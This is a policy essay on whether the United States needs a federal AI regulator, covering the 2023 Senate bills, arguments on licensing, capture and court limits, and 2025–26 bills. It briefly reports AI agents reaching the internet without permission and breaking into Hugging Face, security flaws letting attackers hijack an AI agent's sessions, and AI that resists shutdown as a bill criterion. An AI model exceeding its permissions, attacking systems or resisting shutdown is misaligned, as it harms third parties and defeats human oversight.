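Google, Meta and Microsoft easily met the bill's size requirement in 2023. OpenAI on its own probably didn't, because it was losing money and had far fewer than a billion users. But the bill treated anyone entitled to a quarter of a platform's profits as controlling it, and Microsoft was reportedly entitled to more than a quarter of OpenAI's. ChatGPT could therefore have qualified through Microsoft once it had enough American users. An independent laboratory with an equally dangerous model but few customers would not have qualified, because the bill's test did not measure what a model could do.

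The licence would have been for running a dominant platform. The Milken Institute, a think tank, explains that a company would have had to comply with the bill's requirements to get and keep it. According to a summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office, a platform that repeatedly broke the law would have risked losing its licence. In May, Altman had proposed basing a licence on the capabilities of a company's AI, whereas Warren and Graham wanted a way to discipline very large companies for offences involving competition, privacy, national security and the treatment of users.

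#### Penalties and the AI provisions

The commission could have fined a company up to 15 per cent of its parent's annual revenue. It could also have barred the company from federal contracts for three to seven years, made its chief executive personally liable for damages and penalties, and banned individuals who broke the law from working in the same market. Few American regulators have such powers. These powers would have largely met Blumenthal's demand for enforcement, if the commission had enough staff to build its cases.

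AI was a small part of the bill. The commission could have required dominant platforms to notify it about AI systems they made available to the public. This requirement would not have covered unreleased models, such as the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face three years later. The commission would also have had to set up an AI advisory board within 60 days, but the board would have existed for only 180 days and its advice would not have been binding.

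### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley made their proposal public on 7 and 8 September. It was the only one of the three written mainly about AI, and it was also the least developed. The text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) has five paragraphs, each describing what Congress or companies should do.

The framework would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality and use of its data, and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and it would also have tracked AI's effects on employment and run a public database of models, incidents and failures.

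The framework addressed some of the doubts the senators had raised in May. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to prevent capture. People harmed by AI could have sued, as Hawley had suggested, and Congress would have made clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover AI. State attorneys general might have shared enforcement, which would have given victims somewhere else to turn if the federal body failed them. But the framework set no budget, so it didn't address Blumenthal's main worry.

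Other paragraphs covered export controls on advanced models and chips for China and Russia, labels on AI-generated deepfakes, a right to human review of important decisions, and strict limits on generative AI for children.

The framework lacked many details that a workable law would have needed. It did not define "sophisticated", set the size of any fine or specify how the body's leaders would be chosen. It also left open whether a company would need one licence for its whole business or a new one for each model. If one licence covered the whole business, the body might have had no chance to stop a dangerous model from an already licensed developer.

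| | Bennet–Welch bill (S. 1671) | Warren–Graham bill (S. 2597) | Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Digital platforms, except small ones and news organisations | Most companies that handle personal data, and especially dominant platforms | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses |
| Trigger for the strictest rules | Engagement among users and national impact | Number of users, size of the owner, and dependence of other businesses | A model comparable to GPT-4, or a high-risk use; no numerical threshold |
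| Structure | Five-member commission and an 18-member Code Council | Five-member commission, licensing office and temporary advisory boards | Independent oversight body; membership unspecified |
| Licensing | None | Operators of dominant platforms | AI developers |
| Penalties | Fines, including up to 1 per cent of global revenue a day for very late reports; private lawsuits | Up to 15 per cent of the parent's annual revenue; personal liability for executives; loss of licence | Action by the oversight body and private lawsuits; no amounts |
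| Legal status | Bill, referred to the Commerce Committee | Bill, referred to the Judiciary Committee | Outline, never introduced as a bill |

Suppose one of these proposals had been in force when a company discovered, two weeks before launch, that its model could attack an electricity grid. Bennet and Welch's commission could have demanded information if the company ran a platform, but the company would not have needed the commission's permission to launch. Warren and Graham's commission could have threatened to revoke the company's licence if it was a dominant platform, but probably only after the damage was done. Blumenthal and Hawley's oversight body would have had the best chance of stopping the launch, because the company would have needed a testing programme to hold a licence. But their outline would have required the company to report a bad test result only if Congress had counted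 it as an "adverse incident".

### The September hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September with Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog.

Smith welcomed the framework and supported licensing for advanced models. Microsoft had made a similar proposal that spring, along with "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Dally was more doubtful about what one country's rules could achieve. He argued that AI models are easy to copy and move, and that no company or nation controls a choke point for AI development. This is a serious objection to licensing, although it applies less to the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

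Hartzog worried that Congress would settle for half-measures such as transparency, bias testing and ethical principles. He said these could help but would still let companies build harmful systems as long as they disclosed them. He wanted the law to impose firm duties on companies and ban some uses outright.

At the two hearings, OpenAI and Microsoft publicly supported licensing, but the hearings produced no agreement on what a licence should cover and brought senators no closer to a vote. Senators wrote a joint letter in January 2024, but the outline still did not become a bill.

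### Why did none pass?

Neither bill advanced past its referral to committee. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), a page on a legislation-tracking service, lists a single action for Bennet and Welch's bill, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and records that it "died in committee". The bill had two sponsors, both Democrats. Warren and Graham's bill went to the Judiciary Committee because it amended competition law. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action after that referral and no sponsors besides Warren and Graham.

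Most bills never become law. A committee's chair usually decides whether the committee votes on a bill, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. The 2023 bills would also have had to pass the House, which had a Republican majority. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

The reasons none of the proposals passed are not on record. The Judiciary Committee didn't vote on Warren and Graham's bill, but opposition from its chair is not an obvious explanation, since Durbin had said in May that he hoped Congress would create "a great US agency".

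#### Schumer's forums and roadmap

The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a separate process. In June 2023 he argued that AI was too new and complicated for the usual committee hearings alone. He organised nine "AI Insight Forums" with one other Democrat and two Republicans. The first took place on 13 September, the day after the hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with labour and civil-rights leaders.

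Schumer asked everyone at the meeting whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. They disagreed about what that role should be, including whether it required a new agency. Reporters couldn't attend. Two of the senators who wanted a new regulator had little faith in this process, which was setting the Senate's agenda. Warren objected to the secrecy, and Hawley stayed away, complaining that the Senate was inviting the largest companies to give it private advice.

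Schumer's group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and asked Senate committees to write bills on subjects such as elections, privacy and jobs. It did not recommend a new agency or a licensing regime. Its closest proposal was for committees to work out when the law should require tests of a model before release. Several civil-society groups complained that the roadmap was vague about rules despite being specific about money.

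The roadmap is good evidence that the Senate's leaders had not adopted the idea of an AI regulator. It doesn't prove that the forums kept the bills from passing, since the bills had few sponsors anyway. But the eight months between the first forum and the roadmap gave other senators a reason to wait, and when the roadmap appeared, the presidential election was less than six months away.

#### Biden's executive order

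President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, he required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. California later used the same threshold in SB 53. Biden's order also gave existing departments dozens of other tasks, and the Commerce Department soon set up the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidelines.

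The order did part of what the senators wanted a new agency to do, since the government would learn about the most powerful models before their release. But a president can't create a licensing regime or an independent commission without Congress, and the order gave no official a general power to block a dangerous model.

Some members of Congress may have felt less urgency after the White House issued its executive order, especially since the leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July. This is plausible but speculative. The order could equally have encouraged Congress to put the reporting duty into permanent law, and its weak legal basis was a good reason to do so.

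#### Opposition from industry and free-market groups

The industry was less united behind regulation than it appeared at the May hearing. In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that, instead of a "Department of AI", it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system in which a central body of technical experts would advise each industry's regulators. The investor Marc Andreessen warned the same month that large AI companies were using fears about safety to obtain rules that would protect them from competition. Open-source developers had particular reason to fear licensing, because they can't control what people do with their models after release.

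Free-market groups opposed the proposals on principle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that requiring permission in advance would slow useful inventions and make it harder for newcomers to compete. Republicans with influence over the bills took a similar view. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that received Bennet and Welch's bill, repeatedly warned that heavy regulation would cause America to lose its lead in AI.

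According to the research group OpenSecrets, the number of organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to more than 450 in 2023. The increase shows growing interest in the subject, but not whether the lobbying mostly favoured or opposed regulation, since the lobbyists included hospitals, universities and unions as well as technology companies. No public record shows a particular company persuading a committee chair to block one of these bills.

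#### Could existing agencies do the work?

Montgomery's position had support inside the government. In April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil-rights division had jointly announced that existing law applied to automated systems. A bank that unlawfully refuses a loan is responsible whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. On this view, a new agency would duplicate existing agencies' work and spend its first years hiring staff and arguing over jurisdiction. The other side's best reply was that no existing agency was responsible for checking a general-purpose model before anyone used it in lending, medicine or another regulated field.

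Congress preferred existing agencies when it did act on AI. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including one to establish the AI Safety Institute permanently in law as a source of voluntary standards. Bennet and Welch's proposed commission was not among them. In December a bipartisan House task force recommended relying mainly on each industry's existing regulators. These decisions are the strongest evidence that the 2023 proposals lacked support rather than merely running out of time.

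#### Gridlock, and what it explains

Even a popular technology bill could fail in that Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal sponsored, passed the Senate in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. A new AI regulator would have been far more controversial. But Congress took only about six weeks to pass the April 2024 law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Its supporters had a single target, agreed that it threatened national security, and attached the measure to a foreign-aid package that had to pass.

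The senators who wanted an AI regulator disagreed about its main purpose. Bennet and Welch mainly wanted to supervise platforms, Warren and Graham wanted to restrain dominant companies, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license AI developers. They never combined their proposals into one bill. A merged bill might have failed too, but dividing a small group of supporters among three plans can't have improved the chances of passing any of them.

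There was also no public disaster to push senators to act. Most of the harms they described at the 2023 hearings were familiar ones, such as scams, fake images and lost jobs, and the more extreme dangers were still predictions. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have changed some votes.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so developers no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. The bills had lapsed just over two weeks earlier, and senators who still wanted a regulator had to introduce new ones.

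## Does the United States need a new federal AI agency?

When the 2023 bills lapsed, the case for a regulator rested mostly on predictions. It grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company and the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to force two Anthropic models offline. There is now a good case for letting some federal body demand information about dangerous models and stop their release. The case for a new agency is weaker, because Congress could give those powers to an existing department, and since June 2026 Congress can do much less to protect a new agency from the president.

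### The case for an agency

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in computer science, has guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members follow AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. Members of Congress have to vote on hundreds of subjects, while an agency could employ people who only test models and read safety reports, and who stay after the next election. Hiring them would be difficult, since most federal salaries stop just below $200,000 and AI companies pay far more. Congress has let financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the normal scale, and could do the same for an AI agency.

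An agency would also give one body clear responsibility. At present the Commerce Department's testing centre examines models, another part of the department enforces export controls, the FTC polices deceptive claims, and the Super Intelligence Force advises the president. None of them has a statutory duty to know which dangerous models exist. After the Hugging Face breach, Congress had no official to summon who had been responsible for keeping watch.

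Rules in a statute also go out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about an eighth as many, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover the new model. An agency with the right authority could lower the threshold by rule, without waiting for Congress to pass another law.

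The most important power is the power to stop a release. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue that punishment after the fact is poorly suited to frontier models because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly to other developers. They propose that government set safety standards and require companies to register and report. A supervisory authority could enforce the standards with penalties, or government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to train one.

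A law could let an agency stop releases without requiring licenses, by allowing companies to launch unless the agency objects. The choice between the two matters a great deal if the agency is slow, short of staff or badly led.

The public seems to like the idea. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* cites a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 82 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. But the institute campaigns for AI safety, and people tend to support a new agency when a pollster doesn't mention its cost.

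### The case against

#### Can an agency test for safety?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found practical problems with four proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Officials may be unable to check what a company discloses. A register needs a workable definition of what to register. A licence needs an agreed standard that an applicant can pass or fail, and AI doesn't have one. Auditors also need standards, and someone to supervise them and prevent conflicts of interest.

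Guha and colleagues also warn that regulators can't pursue every goal at once. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, makes both outside research and misuse easier. They see more promise in collecting incident reports, which would show government where harm is occurring before it writes detailed rules.

This is a serious objection to starting with licences, but a weaker objection to having an agency, since someone has to develop the tests. In 1962, Congress first required drug makers to prove that their products worked, but the FDA did not define an adequate trial in regulations until 1970. AI is harder to test, because a drug stays the same during its trial, while a developer may change a model every week.

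#### Would licences protect the largest companies?

In testimony to Congress, Thierer quoted the line "Paperwork favors the powerful" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). If complying with a licence cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, which might even welcome the rule, but 30 per cent for one with sales of $100 million.

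Congress can exempt small developers, as most recent bills do. But an exemption based on revenue would also cover a small company with a dangerous model, so a law that does more to protect competition leaves more risk unregulated. An exemption based on computing power has the same weakness as the fixed threshold above.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Training costs keep falling, so a government trying to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them would eventually have to police an enormous number of developers. Licensing would also leave the market to a few companies, and if thousands of applications depended on the same model, one flaw in it would affect them all. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences where an attacker has to act, such as on computer networks.

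Their argument is strongest against licensing as a way to prevent misuse, since a criminal can use any model that is good enough. It is weaker when the danger comes from the developer. The Hugging Face breach involved one company's unreleased models, and a regulator could have prevented it by supervising that company, even if every other developer had ignored the rules. Better defences at Hugging Face might also have prevented it, so the two approaches are compatible.

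#### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. AI companies have many ways to do this. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, and 15 described companies influencing which problems government works on. The same people also move between the companies, safety organisations and government, because few people have the relevant knowledge.

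However, capture is a matter of degree, and a regulator that industry partly controls may still be stricter than a company that regulates itself. Congress can also make capture harder by making officials wait some years after leaving before they can join a company they oversaw, requiring disclosure of their meetings with industry, and letting several states enforce parallel laws.

Some supporters of regulation want competing private verifiers, licensed by government, to do most of the checking. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, argues that government should set one public standard and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. Government would then need to hire fewer experts. But developers would choose their verifiers, which could encourage verifiers to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers of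 securities gave many risky securities their highest grade. Officials would therefore need enough expertise to recognise a lenient verifier and revoke its licence, so part of the original staffing problem would remain.

#### Delay

The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, and a frontier developer might replace its model twice in that time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025) opposes a "Department of AI" for this sort of reason. It predicts "bureaucratic meddling" and recommends that Congress update the rules of existing regulators instead.

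A review based on American merger law would be quicker. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the merger they have to persuade a judge. An AI law could work the same way, which would limit delay but also let a dangerous model through whenever officials ran out of time. A longer wait would make sense for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them after release.

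#### Political abuse

A president could use an AI regulator to punish a company that criticised him or to force changes in what its models tell people about politics. Londono, of the Cato Institute, worries about this sort of abuse and wants any law to set a clear threshold for what counts as a catastrophe and to require a judge's approval before the government shuts a model down.

Both safeguards are sensible, and the second could still allow an emergency response. Judges already issue some search warrants and restraining orders within hours, and a statute could let officials suspend a model for a few days while they seek approval. It is less clear that a judge could evaluate the evidence. If the government's case rested on a classified test showing that a model could design a virus, the judge would probably defer to the officials. The safeguard would then mainly catch cases with obviously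 political motives, which are the cases that worry Londono most.

### How two Supreme Court decisions limit an agency

#### *Loper Bright* and the agency's power

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled the 40-year-old doctrine of *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means. They can consider the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

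*Loper Bright* weakens the argument that an agency can adapt faster than Congress. Suppose Congress told an agency to license "advanced AI models" without defining them, and the agency decided that the term covered a small model trained on a larger one's answers. If the developer sued, the agency would probably have won under *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether the small model was "advanced", perhaps years after the agency made its rule.

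Congress can avoid much of the problem with careful drafting, because the Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion. A law could set the threshold at 10^26 operations, let the agency change it by rule, and list the factors the agency must consider. Judges would then check whether the agency had stayed within that authority and properly explained its decision. *Loper Bright* also left in place courts' more deferential review of an agency's factual findings, which matters for mostly factual questions such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

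#### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the agency's independence

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court upheld the firings in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), where Chief Justice John Roberts listed the FTC's executive powers: making binding rules, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing in federal court. An AI agency would need at least one of these powers, and probably all three.

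The majority thinks presidential control makes agencies more accountable, because voters can punish a president for what his officials do. It also argues that an agency independent of the president often ends up serving Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had designed many agencies to decide based on nonpartisan expertise, and that "chaos will follow", as ABA Journal reports. Both arguments have some merit for AI. Voters could blame a president for a catastrophe, but a ruling on one model's cyber tests is unlikely to change the result of an election.

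The possible exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency could hardly claim that exception.

Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests setting a quorum, which prevents a commission from acting with too few members, and requiring more than a simple majority vote. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act. The president's party would then need at least one vote from the other party to block a model.

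But the president could dismiss the two opposing members and leave their seats empty, and the commission could then do nothing. No company could launch a new model if the law required a license, while any model could go ahead, however dangerous, if the law let companies launch unless the commission objected. The voting rule prevents a president from misusing the commission's power to act, but makes it easier to disable the commission. A law might therefore need different voting rules for different decisions, such as a simple majority for a short emergency suspension and four votes for a permanent ban.

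One of the main reasons to prefer a commission to an office in a department is much weaker after *Slaughter*. A commission's public votes and dissents would still help outsiders notice political pressure, but an office would be quicker to set up.

### Could existing bodies do the job?

Free-market groups usually answer that AI needs many regulators. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, compares a single rulebook for AI to one covering both electricity generation and toasters. The comparison is a good argument against letting one agency regulate every use of AI, from medical scans to loan applications. But electricity generation has its own specialised regulators, and a nuclear plant needs a federal licence regardless of how its customers use the power. A frontier AI agency could likewise supervise the largest models and leave their uses to other regulators.

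#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That could include releasing a model without reasonable security. The FTC can also demand documents, as it did from OpenAI in July 2023. In 2026 it opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

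The FTC would find it hard to become the main regulator of frontier AI. Bennet's office complained in 2023 that the agency acted late and lacked expert staff. It also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its broad rules, and it has no power to review models before release. Stretching its powers could lead to lawsuits. A Trump order directed the FTC to use its rule against deception to override state AI laws, but legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* that Congress had never authorised this.

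The FTC's priorities also change with the president. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review whether investigations begun under Biden placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation. The inquiry into the leading developers came a year later, under the same president.

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant expertise. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined these flaws with another technique could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said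 it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI had agreed to the test, and CAISI has no general power to test a company that refuses. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes a heated debate in the previous Congress over whether CAISI's predecessor should have any regulatory powers. Giving CAISI such powers might make companies less open with its staff, who now act as advisers, but companies could no longer withdraw when a test became inconvenient.

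The opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (Colorado Politics, 2026) proposes that Congress write lasting principles into law and that NIST develop tests that other agencies and companies could apply. This would use NIST's strengths without giving it enforcement powers, so someone else would still have to decide what happens when a model fails a test.

#### Liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would rely on the courts. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act has the same aim. Under either bill, a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer route to compensation. A lawsuit could also force a developer to hand over internal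 emails. Federal judges have life tenure, so a president cannot dismiss them.

In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than safety regulation when companies know much more than officials about the risks, and when a regulator is expensive to run. He favoured regulation when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or could escape being sued. Frontier AI meets both of the conditions for regulation, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and after a biological attack it might be impossible to prove which model helped. But the companies also know more than officials about the risks, which favours liability.

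Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, and this applies to AI. Liability is suited to frequent, traceable harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, while a power to stop a model is suited to rare harms that no court could put right. Hawley has sponsored both kinds of bill.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

#### The Energy Department's testing programme

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal replaced their 2023 outline with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The Energy Department, which has nuclear-weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information about their models, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying.

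If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, seemed likely, the bill would let the department develop options for Congress, including nationalisation. This is a much smaller power than Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describes when it objects that the department could nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous. The fine of $1 million a day is also a limited deterrent, since a company with revenue in the tens of billions could afford $365 million a year.

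#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would put an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from their Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). They published that 269-page draft on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), which is probably why Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act to June 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July.

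The duties increase with the size of the developer. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that the under secretary could change by rule. That sort of express authority would help after *Loper Bright*. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed verifiers to check them continually. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

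The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use improves on the 2023 proposals, because the Hugging Face attack came from models inside the company. The weakness is that the risk must be "imminent". In May, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but few people would have called a catastrophe imminent then. Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies close gaps in their safeguards.

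#### Warner's AI Safety Board

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release. Trump's June order asks for 30 days' access, which is voluntary. On 29 September, the day Trump signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators support it. Warner promised to keep trying.

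#### The Sanders–Casar pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and would bar the release of superintelligence. The pause would make AI companies want Congress to create an agency as soon as possible, whereas under the other bills they benefit from delay.

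The reach of the Sanders-Casar bill depends on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring say its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, existing models would qualify. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill's measures some of the most radical in the history of American legislation. A pause would also not stop developers in China, and opponents of an agency could prolong the pause by refusing to create one.

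The table applies each design to the company that discovers, two weeks before launch, that its model can attack an electricity grid.

| Bill | Who would oversee the developer? | What would happen in the grid example? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | The company couldn't lawfully launch without complying with the testing programme |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An under secretary of commerce, with licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary could stop the launch after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
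| Warner | AI Safety Board | The board would already have had access for 31 days |
| Sanders–Casar | A future agency | Development would probably have stopped earlier, under the pause |

Other bills are narrower. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror. Moran's bill would create little new bureaucracy and give any later regulator the evidence that Guha and colleagues think it needs.

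### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. Six days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. But in June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had already lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act.

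By 2025 OpenAI had moved much further away from supporting mandatory federal rules. In March it proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return. In May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier he had recommended a similar requirement to another committee. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI again asked for mandatory national safety rules.

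Anthropic asked for less regulation at first, but moved towards it more steadily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests, and asked for more money for NIST. In October 2024 the company warned that governments had about 18 months to act and called for "targeted" rules based on published safety policies. In July 2025 it proposed a federal transparency law for the largest developers. Amodei did not ask for the government to have the power to block a release until June 2026.

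Political donations reflect the same division. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports them.

Either company may have sincerely changed its mind as the evidence changed. But OpenAI supported licensing when a law seemed distant, opposed prior approval when the new administration did, and returned to supporting mandatory rules after its own agents had caused a scandal. Anthropic asked for stricter rules as it grew into one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply. Congress should treat both companies' support as useful information about what is technically possible, and judge a bill by whether it would still bind them if they changed their minds again. According to AP, it is still unclear how much oversight the companies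 would accept.

### What are the prospects after the November 2026 elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't show that voters want an agency, since many were angry about the electricity and water that data centres use.

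The new Democratic majorities can pass a bill with modest Republican help but are far too small to override a veto. If Democrats stay united, they need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. With everyone voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and his March framework specifically opposed a new AI rulemaking body, so a separate agency is one of the parts of any bill most likely to provoke a veto.

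Some Republicans might still cooperate. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. It already has more than two dozen members, about the number Beyer once thought were paying attention to the issue. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House framework. That approach might produce a law, but the law probably wouldn't create a new regulator.

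#### Which committee would write the law?

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to a *Semafor* report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

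This rivalry has already affected the bills. Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan divided the Great American AI Act into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rivalry also influences where a regulator would sit, because a committee that oversees an existing department has reason to put the new powers there. Committees can keep competing after an agency is created. Soon after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, 88 committees and subcommittees claimed some authority over it.

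The FRONTIER Act had looked like the most promising bill. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a House vote on a combined package in December. But Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without him, according to a *Politico* report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte, whose name is on the July bill, had not agreed to the changes.

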